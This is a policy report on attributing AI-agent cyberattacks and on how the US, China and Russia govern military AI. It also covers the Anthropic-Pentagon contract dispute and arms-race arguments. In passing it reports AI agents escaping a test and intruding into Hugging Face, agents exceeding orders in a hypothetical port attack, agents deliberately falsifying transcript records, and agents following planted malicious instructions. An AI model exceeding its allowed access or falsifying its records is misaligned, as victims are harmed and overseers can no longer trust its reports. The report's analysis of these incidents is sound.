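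The knowledge requirement leaves a large gap for AI accidents. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, but OpenAI did not realize this until nine days later. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, the US government could hardly have known earlier than the company.

### One intrusion with three possible authors

Suppose AI agents running in country A break into the network of a port in country B, copy its shipping records and shut down its cargo system for two days. The attack would leave the same technical traces whoever was responsible.

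If A's intelligence service ordered the intrusion, A is responsible, however much of the work the agents did. The case is harder if the service wanted only the records and the agents shut down the cargo system on their own. A would probably still be responsible for the shutdown, because a state organ's conduct counts as the state's even when an official goes beyond instructions. But lawyers wrote that rule with human officials in mind, and it is not settled how it applies to software.

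A is responsible for a contractor's attack on the port if A told the contractor to break in or effectively controlled the operation. If the contractor acted on its own initiative, hoping to sell the records, A has at most a duty to stop the attack once it finds out.

In the remaining version, a private company in A was testing the agents and they escaped. A is not responsible for the intrusion, and its duty to act begins when it learns what is happening. B's port may be able to sue the company under national law. If A's army had been running the test, the conduct would be attributed to A even though no one intended it, because the 2001 articles contain no general requirement of intent. Whether the accident was unlawful would then depend on the particular obligation.

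These differences determine how B may respond. If A has broken an obligation, B may take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending an obligation it owes A under a trade agreement. B must use them to make A comply, not to punish it. If B takes them against the wrong state, B has itself broken the law.

### What the answer changes

Officials would have to identify the adversary under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran from spring 2025, in which participants played senior US officials after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. Participants who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Participants wanted China to join a broad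 coalition if terrorists were responsible, and wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI.

The United States could not prepare to fight China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The exercises show how a group of informed people reasoned, not how a government would behave. About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the scenario was written so that the culprit would turn out to be a rogue AI.

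The policy tools also depend on the author. For the port intrusion, the differences would be roughly as follows.

| Who was behind it | Who can respond to a threat or a norm | Where an export control could apply | Who must consent to verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's intelligence service | A's government | Foreign suppliers of its chips or models | A's government |
| A contractor | The contractor, and A's government if it has influence over it | Foreign suppliers of the contractor | The contractor, and in practice A's government |
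| Nobody: a private test went wrong | The company, about its future tests | Foreign suppliers of the company, if it has any | The company, or A's government through its own laws |

Deterrence changes most in the last case, because no one made a decision to attack the port that a threat could have prevented, although the prospect of paying damages might have made the company more careful. A norm against attacking ports would also have to work through the developer, who could train the agents to respect it. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to attack Hugging Face on ethical grounds, but far too few to stop the attack.

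An export control can apply only when a supplier in one country serves a customer in another. GTG-1002 was such a customer, using a model supplied by an American company. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running a model it had developed itself, so there was no transfer for a government to forbid.

Verification requires someone with the authority to admit inspectors. OpenAI admitted them in August 2026, but it chose the dates and kept the right to redact. A government that let inspectors into a military laboratory would probably demand at least as much control. An AI agent operating outside its owner's control has no authority to admit anyone, so inspectors would have to deal with the owner.

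A state that ordered an intrusion would have reason to claim that its agents acted on their own. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted a way to tell accidents from deliberate attacks. The best evidence would be the agents' instructions and records of what they did, but the records may be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that over 7 per cent of the transcripts in the OpenAI investigation contained outputs that agents deliberately falsified, although these were small tests that were easy to notice. To prove that an accident was real, a government might have to show a rival its own cyber unit's records during a crisis.

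## How the United States, China and Russia govern their own military AI

A government that blames an intrusion on its own runaway AI agents is more credible if it already had rules for those agents. Calling a rival's AI ungoverned is partly a claim about such rules, and outsiders can check some of it. They can check more about the United States than about China or Russia, because it publishes far more about how it governs military AI.

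All three countries are subject to the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. China and Russia have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but its armed forces review new weapons as a matter of policy. None of the three routinely publishes its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

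### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a semi-autonomous system, the operator selects the target or group of targets. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

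Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or otherwise stop or ask the operator for instructions. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, says in a summary of the 2023 version of the policy that the weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions.

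Suppose a company offers the army a drone that attacks tanks. If an operator picks a tank on a screen and the drone only steers itself there, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. If the operator sends the drone to search a valley and its software picks the tank, it needs both approvals. A software update could turn the first drone into the second, so the rule depends on somebody noticing the change.

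Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles, for example against a salvo of missiles too fast for people to handle one by one. The exemption also covers supervised systems that defend deployed drones, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

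The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 version, told reporters that it does not prohibit developing any particular weapon system and does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version exempted cyber weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The 2023 version keeps the cyber exemption. An American military AI agent that broke into foreign networks would therefore fall outside the country's best-known rule on autonomous weapons, as would a program that only recommends targets for people to approve.

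Critics object most to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) says that neither version of the directive explains it, and adds that the United States would lose exclusive control of any autonomous weapons it transferred abroad. American diplomats have replied that the word is deliberately flexible, because a missile defence battery and a drone searching for targets need different amounts of human judgement. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the decision to officials whose reasoning outsiders never see. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, notes that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" and that the process has little transparency. A legal review is still required when officials grant a waiver.

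The 2023 reissue changed the directive only modestly. The Arms Control Association found that the overall policy stayed the same and that the department's ethical principles for AI were among the significant additions. A larger change may come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version, but a 2023 law requires it to notify Congress's defence committees of changes, so the committees may know more than the public.

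A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how he would limit the risks if an update shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed updating but not replacing.

### The American push for speed

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

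The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, and there is no public evidence that the board has acted on it. But the directive's senior review is a departmental policy, so the memorandum's wording would allow the board to waive it.

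Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services within 180 days. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that this was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which wanted a contractual bar on fully autonomous weapons. Under a contract with that language, the supplier would no longer separately restrain the military, so the military's own rules would matter more.

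Trump's June memorandum calls for both speed and control. It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum and the associated guidance, which had forbidden uses such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The commitment to human action in nuclear decisions survives because Congress had separately written it into a policy statement in its defence act for 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the June memorandum as the national security part of a wider programme to speed up AI and roll back Biden-era oversight requirements.

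American officials also revised the military's targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published its account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor it. It also suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts may be correct, because the Pentagon was describing its present systems and the doctrine anticipates greater autonomy in future ones.

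On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operation. Without waiting for the command, the army has issued guidance calling for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and fires (systems that shoot at targets) by the 2028 fiscal year, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would give a similar command authority to run operational tests, so the organisation under pressure to deliver autonomous weapons would also help judge whether they work.

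The best outside evidence on whether the department follows its own guidance comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow six principles that the Pentagon issued in 2021. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

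Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and several were at an early stage. The principles are guidance in a memorandum, so a project can depart from them without violating Directive 3000.09. Even so, the survey provides more information about compliance than anything China or Russia has published about its own forces.

### China's civilian rules, military doctrine and diplomatic papers

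China's civilian AI rules are detailed, but they bind companies rather than the armed forces. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI, for example, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service, so a model on a closed military network would fall outside them. China's Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces.

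The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own rules, including new regulations on testing military equipment that took effect in February 2022, but state media described these only in outline. China does not appear to have published a military directive on autonomy in weapons like the American one. Its public doctrine emphasizes ambition more than restraint. The PLA describes future warfare as "intelligentized", which roughly means that AI is used throughout weapons, planning and command. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for such warfare and kept the definition vague on purpose. Analysts therefore rely on articles by Chinese officers and academics, who may be describing policy, arguing for it or guessing at it.

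China is more explicit at the UN. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2018 China told the other members that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it remains under human control and people can suspend it at any time. China's paper gives an unacceptable weapon five features:

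- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Most readers take the paper to mean that a weapon must have all five features to meet its definition. A drone that hunts for tanks without a radio link might have the first three, but it would fall outside the definition if its software could tell a tank from a bus or if its model stayed fixed after launch. An army would have little reason to want a weapon with all five, since such a weapon would endanger the army's own troops. China could support a ban on these weapons and give up almost nothing it is likely to build.

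The paper commits China, at least politically, to weapons whose operation people can suspend. No public information shows whether the PLA has turned this commitment into engineering requirements.

### What Chinese military tenders show

Since the PLA publishes little about its rules, researchers have studied what it tries to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals, which invite suppliers to offer a product or research project that meets a stated need. The PLA published these requests between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2024. A review of the study by the security company Rescana, *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List*, puts the number at over 9,000. The study concentrated on command, communications, computing, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

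The researchers found that the PLA was pursuing AI in every domain of war. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a companion article by the same three researchers. Its examples include drone swarms, deepfake tools, ship tracking, and systems that find targets on land, at sea and in space. Some projects concerned autonomous decision-making. The PLA also favoured prototypes and short deadlines, which suggests that it wants to experiment widely before deciding what to field.

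A request shows what some part of an army wanted and was willing to publish, but not whether a supplier delivered the system, whether it worked or whether a unit now uses it. CSET's web page for *China's Military AI Wish List* recommends continued monitoring to spot early signs of operational deployment. The most secret programmes may not appear in published requests at all. A request for targeting software also wouldn't normally reveal who must approve a strike, so even a complete set of tenders would not show how the PLA governs the systems it buys.

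Contract awards are stronger evidence because the buyer has chosen a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations. The leading recipients were state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA. Beijing can probably direct such suppliers more easily than it could scattered start-ups. But an award doesn't prove delivery either, and outside checks are difficult. Reuters could not verify all the PLA tenders in a different collection it reviewed, and the Chinese defence ministry did not respond to its questions, according to the version of its report in BusinessWorld.

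### Russia's reliance on existing law and its record in Ukraine

Russia says existing international law is enough. Its papers for the CCW accept that people should remain in control of autonomous weapons and list ways to keep that control, such as making the system more reliable, limiting its targets and where and how long it is used, or letting an operator intervene. Russia leaves the choice among them to each state and rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which many other states favour, as political. In 2022 its defence ministry adopted a concept for AI in weapons, which Russia shared with the CCW. The concept sets out principles but no public procedure for approving a weapon comparable to the one in Directive 3000.09.

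Russia, like China, defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly, as unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any involvement of an operator. Ordnance includes bombs and missiles, so Russia could argue that the definition doesn't cover loitering munitions, which are drones that destroy themselves when they hit their targets. These drones are among the weapons Russia has used most in Ukraine.

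The war in Ukraine has provided some evidence of how Russian forces use AI in practice. Photographs from Kyiv in March 2022 showed the wreckage of a KUB drone, whose maker had advertised that it could recognise objects in real time. Nobody established that it had chosen a target by itself. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI and carried an Nvidia computing module. The report comes from one side in the war, but the module is physical evidence that the drone could run such software. Wreckage rarely shows whether an operator was still choosing the targets when a drone struck.

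Better evidence of unlawful conduct comes from drones that people were steering. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in and around Kherson amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. It found that the operators watched their victims through live video and used their control of the drones to kill them. A human in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee lawful use, and in this case the failure lay in the force's orders or discipline.

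### How the comparison has changed since 2023

*Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2023) compares how the three countries were developing autonomous weapons and what they argued in the CCW. It describes the United States as preferring voluntary measures and its own internal policy, Russia as opposing new rules, and China as supporting a ban in terms that left its intentions ambiguous. It also argues that when armies use weapons with autonomous features, their practice shapes expectations about how much human control is normal, even without a negotiated rule.

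Much of that argument has proved correct. Russian and Ukrainian forces now routinely fight with drones that have some onboard autonomy, while the CCW has not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia announced a separate branch for unmanned systems in November 2025, and the planned American command reflects lessons from the same war.

The description of the United States is the most out of date. In 2023 the United States was the only one of the three countries with a detailed public directive and officials who promoted it abroad. The directive still appears to be in force, but its replacement is overdue and the officials responsible for it have orders to remove barriers. China's diplomatic position has changed less, and researchers now have far more evidence of what the PLA wants to buy.

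Secrecy still prevents a judgement on several points that matter for deciding whether any of these forces is well governed.

| State | Main public source on its rules | Outside evidence on compliance | What outsiders cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 | Surveys by the GAO, reports to Congress | Which weapons passed review or received waivers, and what the classified annex to the June 2026 memorandum contains |
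| China | Papers for the UN | Almost none | Whether the PLA's tests cover human control, and which of the systems it sought are in use |
| Russia | Papers for the UN and the 2022 concept | Wreckage, and investigations of attacks in Ukraine | Which drones choose their own targets, and what orders their crews receive |

The evidence does not support calling any of the three militaries ungoverned by its own government. Each has a chain of command that could forbid a weapon, and none has publicly admitted losing control of one. The evidence also doesn't show which of them controls its weapons most tightly. The United States publishes more than China or Russia, so its failings are easier to find, and a simple count of known lapses would be biased against it.

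### Reliability and speed

Even without treaties or foreign pressure, armies have a reason to control their AI, because commanders want weapons that hit the intended target, stop when ordered to and do not attack their own troops. According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops must be "very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. Chinese defence writers have also worried in print about whether they can trust AI systems in combat. A government that depends on its army's loyalty has a further reason to want weapons that follow orders.

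This incentive is real but often takes effect only after something has gone wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The United States had strong reasons to avoid these deaths, yet its forces discovered the weakness in combat. Directive 3000.09 exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised air defences of this sort.

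The wish for obedient weapons also does little to protect people on the other side. A commander loses his own aircraft and trained crews if his air defences malfunction, but when a cheap attack drone hits the wrong house, it mainly harms the people who live there. He may accept many such errors if most of the drones get through. Software that recommends targets can be unreliable for months before anyone on the user's side suffers for it, because a bad recommendation looks much like a good one until somebody investigates the strike.

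The pressure for speed comes from the battlefield as well as from politicians. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is more useful. An enemy may also change its jamming before testing is finished. In September 2026 Hegseth told his department to complete legal reviews of anti-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. A slow review can lead to deaths at a base under drone attack, but this argument for speed is weaker for a weapon that an army may not need for five years.

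Rivals' haste adds to the pressure to move quickly. CSET recommends that American leaders respond to China's rapid prototyping by speeding up acquisition and experimentation, while still adopting AI responsibly. Chinese officers can read about the Autonomous Warfare Command and conclude that China should speed up in response to the United States.

In the United States, the incentive to field systems quickly appears to outweigh the incentive to make them reliable, at least for now. Hegseth's strategy explicitly treats delay as the greater risk, and the office that teaches responsible AI is mostly unstaffed. In Russia, the war favors systems that work within weeks. The evidence on China is limited. The PLA's short deadlines suggest haste, but a cautious army would also build prototypes to find out what fails. Armies probably care most about reliability in nuclear command and in expensive systems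 they cannot afford to lose, and least in cheap drones and targeting software, which they are adopting fastest.

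## The argument that rivals are unconstrained

Officials who want to field military AI faster often justify the hurry by what the other side will do. Their argument usually has three premises:

1. Rivals will not observe limits on AI.
2. AI without limits gives a military advantage.
3. Limits on one's own side therefore cost security.

Some people conclude from this that their country should drop its own limits. Others conclude that it should deny rivals the means of building advanced AI, mainly chips. A government can do either without the other. It could, for example, keep every rule on its own weapons while refusing to sell chips. Dropping limits makes sense only if they reduce the country's security, but denying chips could be justified even if they don't, because better computers make a hostile army more dangerous whatever rules one's own army follows.

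### Who has used the argument, and for what

In 2021 Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, raised the possibility of "an authoritarian regime, like Russia" developing weaponized AI. The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Prepared for Lethal Robotic Weapons Systems Unconstrained by Ethics?* presented this as a warning that US forces might be unable to match such weapons because US forces had to keep a human in the loop. The phrase "unconstrained by ethics" was the journalist's, and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons has never explicitly required a human in the loop. Groen himself seems to have rejected the premise that AI is more effective in combat without ethical limits. He told reporters that building in ethical principles from the start meant "we actually gain tempo and speed and capability".

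The case for denial appears most clearly in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, published by FDD as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). The witness argued that the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China would strengthen the Chinese military in areas from nuclear weapons to autonomous drones, and urged Congress to reverse it. The testimony does not propose loosening any limit on American military AI.

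In *Red Lines*, a June report for CNAS, Remler (2026) traces the most serious risks of Chinese AI to the country's political system. A 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation to assist intelligence work, and Remler argues that no company there could refuse a request from the Communist Party. He also complains that Western researchers and regulators have concentrated on American developers and so exaggerated the dangers of their systems. His six recommendations call for gathering and sharing more information, for example by publishing a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release and meeting allies every month. Despite his complaint about the focus on American developers, he does not recommend fewer limits at home.

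President Trump comes closest to concluding that the United States should do without limits. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he posted on 21 September 2026, naming China as the main threat. He then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an article by a scholar of international relations who disagrees with him. Trump was talking mostly about regulation of the AI industry, and his memorandum of June 2026 still requires AI that people can control for the armed forces. Although his administration resists limits at home, it also approved the H200 sales, which give China some of the means that advocates of denial want to withhold.

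### Whether rivals observe limits

The claim that nobody restrains Chinese AI is false, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Remler. Chinese developers must register their public AI products, pass a security assessment before release, and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, though these rules don't cover the army. Remler regards the rules as instruments of political control, not safety measures in the Western sense. He may be right, but that would be a complaint about whose interests the limits serve.

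A more defensible claim is that outsiders cannot confirm what limits a rival's army observes. That is a good reason not to rely on the army's restraint, but it isn't evidence that the army has no limits.

The argument for dropping one's own limits depends on a stronger claim, that rivals would refuse limits even if everybody else accepted them. Chinese officials say the opposite. Business Standard reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Security Council on 23 September 2026 for "a consensus-based global governance framework", and that Xi Jinping called for strong oversight of AI at a conference in Shanghai. Such statements are easy to make, and requiring consensus gives every government a veto. China's poor compliance with its 2015 cybersecurity agreement with Washington is another reason for doubt. But no binding treaty on military AI exists, so the claim that China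 would refuse limits remains untested.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government, with particular emphasis on robots and other physical uses. In his account, they do not expect the first country to reach AGI to win everything. A government that did expect this would have little reason to accept a limit. The spending figures are consistent with his account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

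Low spending might only show that China can't afford to race. Chan acknowledges that Chinese companies are short of chips and capital, that some of them talk about reaching AGI, and that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. His testimony weakens the claim that China would risk everything to be first, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept limits on drones or cyber operations, which require nothing like AGI.

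### Whether AI without limits gives an advantage

Some limits slow an army down, such as requiring an operator to approve each shot during a missile salvo, but in other cases the delay may be small. The National Interest describes a US Army exercise, Project Convergence, in which software helped troops attack targets within seconds of detecting them while people still made the decision. An exercise is easier than a battle, but this one suggests that human approval need not take long if the software presents the choice well.

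Other limits make a system work better. Remler reports that agents based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. An enemy who could plant such instructions in the messages or documents that an agent reads might turn it against its owner. The figure describes commercial models, and the Chinese army may protect its own versions better. Even so, the premise that missing safeguards are an advantage is weaker for agents with access to an army's own networks than for cheap drones.

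Remler argues that policymakers should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. This raises a separate difficulty for those who want to win by going faster, because a Chinese system that can run its own cyber campaign threatens the United States even if an American system is better. A better American model may help with defence, for example by finding software flaws before an attacker does, but it doesn't by itself repair a hospital's computers.

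### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US government punished Anthropic, one of its suppliers, for insisting on limits on how its AI models could be used. American agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

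In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later remarked that the two measures were contradictory, because the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a threat.

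Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

Anthropic defended one restriction by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and the other by saying that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

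The Pentagon answered that a private company should have no veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that an army faces "operational uncertainty" if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over some lawful uses of it.

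These reasons concern the Pentagon's freedom of action more than anything China or Russia was doing. A military could object to a supplier's veto even if it had no rivals in AI. It could also adopt both of Anthropic's restrictions as its own rules while refusing to let a company impose them. The dispute was therefore partly about who should set limits, as well as whether to have them.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the courts split. On 27 August Judge Lin of the California court struck down the designation under a defence procurement statute. She ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon had not rebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March,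 the day after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a contract. She agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law. The two courts' views of the technology are compatible, because a company that can't alter a delivered model can still train refusals into the next one before delivery. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, but a test might miss a refusal that appears only in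 unusual circumstances.

In April the appeals court had declined to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued, because it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The designation that survived still keeps Anthropic's products out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but it does not bar them from the rest of the federal government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The petition was still pending two days later,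 and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would grant it.

### What one's own limits cost

The court record contains little evidence that Anthropic's two restrictions harmed national security. While they were in force, a Pentagon agency spent 18 months vetting the company and cleared it to support top secret work. Government lawyers pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon says that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and if that is true, a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have stopped anything it was doing.

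The Pentagon has a better case about the future. A restriction that does no harm in peacetime could matter a great deal in a war where the enemy jams every radio link, and that would be a bad time to renegotiate a contract. No one can measure this harm in advance. But removing the supplier also has a downside, since the Pentagon would lose a model that Hegseth told Anthropic had "exquisite capabilities". Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former security officials went further, arguing in a court filing that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

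Another worry is that limits on the whole industry would slow American companies down while Chinese ones carried on. The article in Business Standard argues that China would slow down too. Chinese companies have perhaps a tenth of America's computing power and rely on distillation, so their progress depends on having better American models to copy. The article uses an analogy from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which America is a speedboat and China is the water skier it pulls, who slows down when the boat does.

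How much an American slowdown would also slow China depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. Chan considers distillation serious but says it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. Suppose half of China's progress depends on American models and the United States halves its speed. China would then lose a quarter of its speed, and the American lead would shrink or grow more slowly. China would slow down as much as the United States only if it depended entirely on copying. The speedboat analogy therefore supports the claim that restraint gives up less of the American lead than it seems to, but not that it gives up none. The analogy also applies only to limits that slow the development of better models, and not, for example, to a ban on letting an existing model choose targets.

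Some limits at home also keep American AI away from rivals. The same article cites an Anthropic report of 10 September 2026 on people in China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere who used Claude for cyber operations, surveillance and weapons development. A company that stopped screening its customers might grow faster, but it would serve more of these people. Here the two conclusions conflict, because ending the screening would give rivals the AI that others want to deny them.

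### A game with two states

A simple game shows why a government might race even if it would prefer that everyone held back. Suppose states A and B each choose whether to restrain their military AI or race. The payoffs below are invented, and A's payoff is listed first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained.

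The game supports part of the argument for dropping limits, since a state that restrains itself alone gets the worst result. But B races because it faces the same payoffs as A, not because it is lawless or indifferent to safety. An analyst in B's capital could write the same three premises about A.

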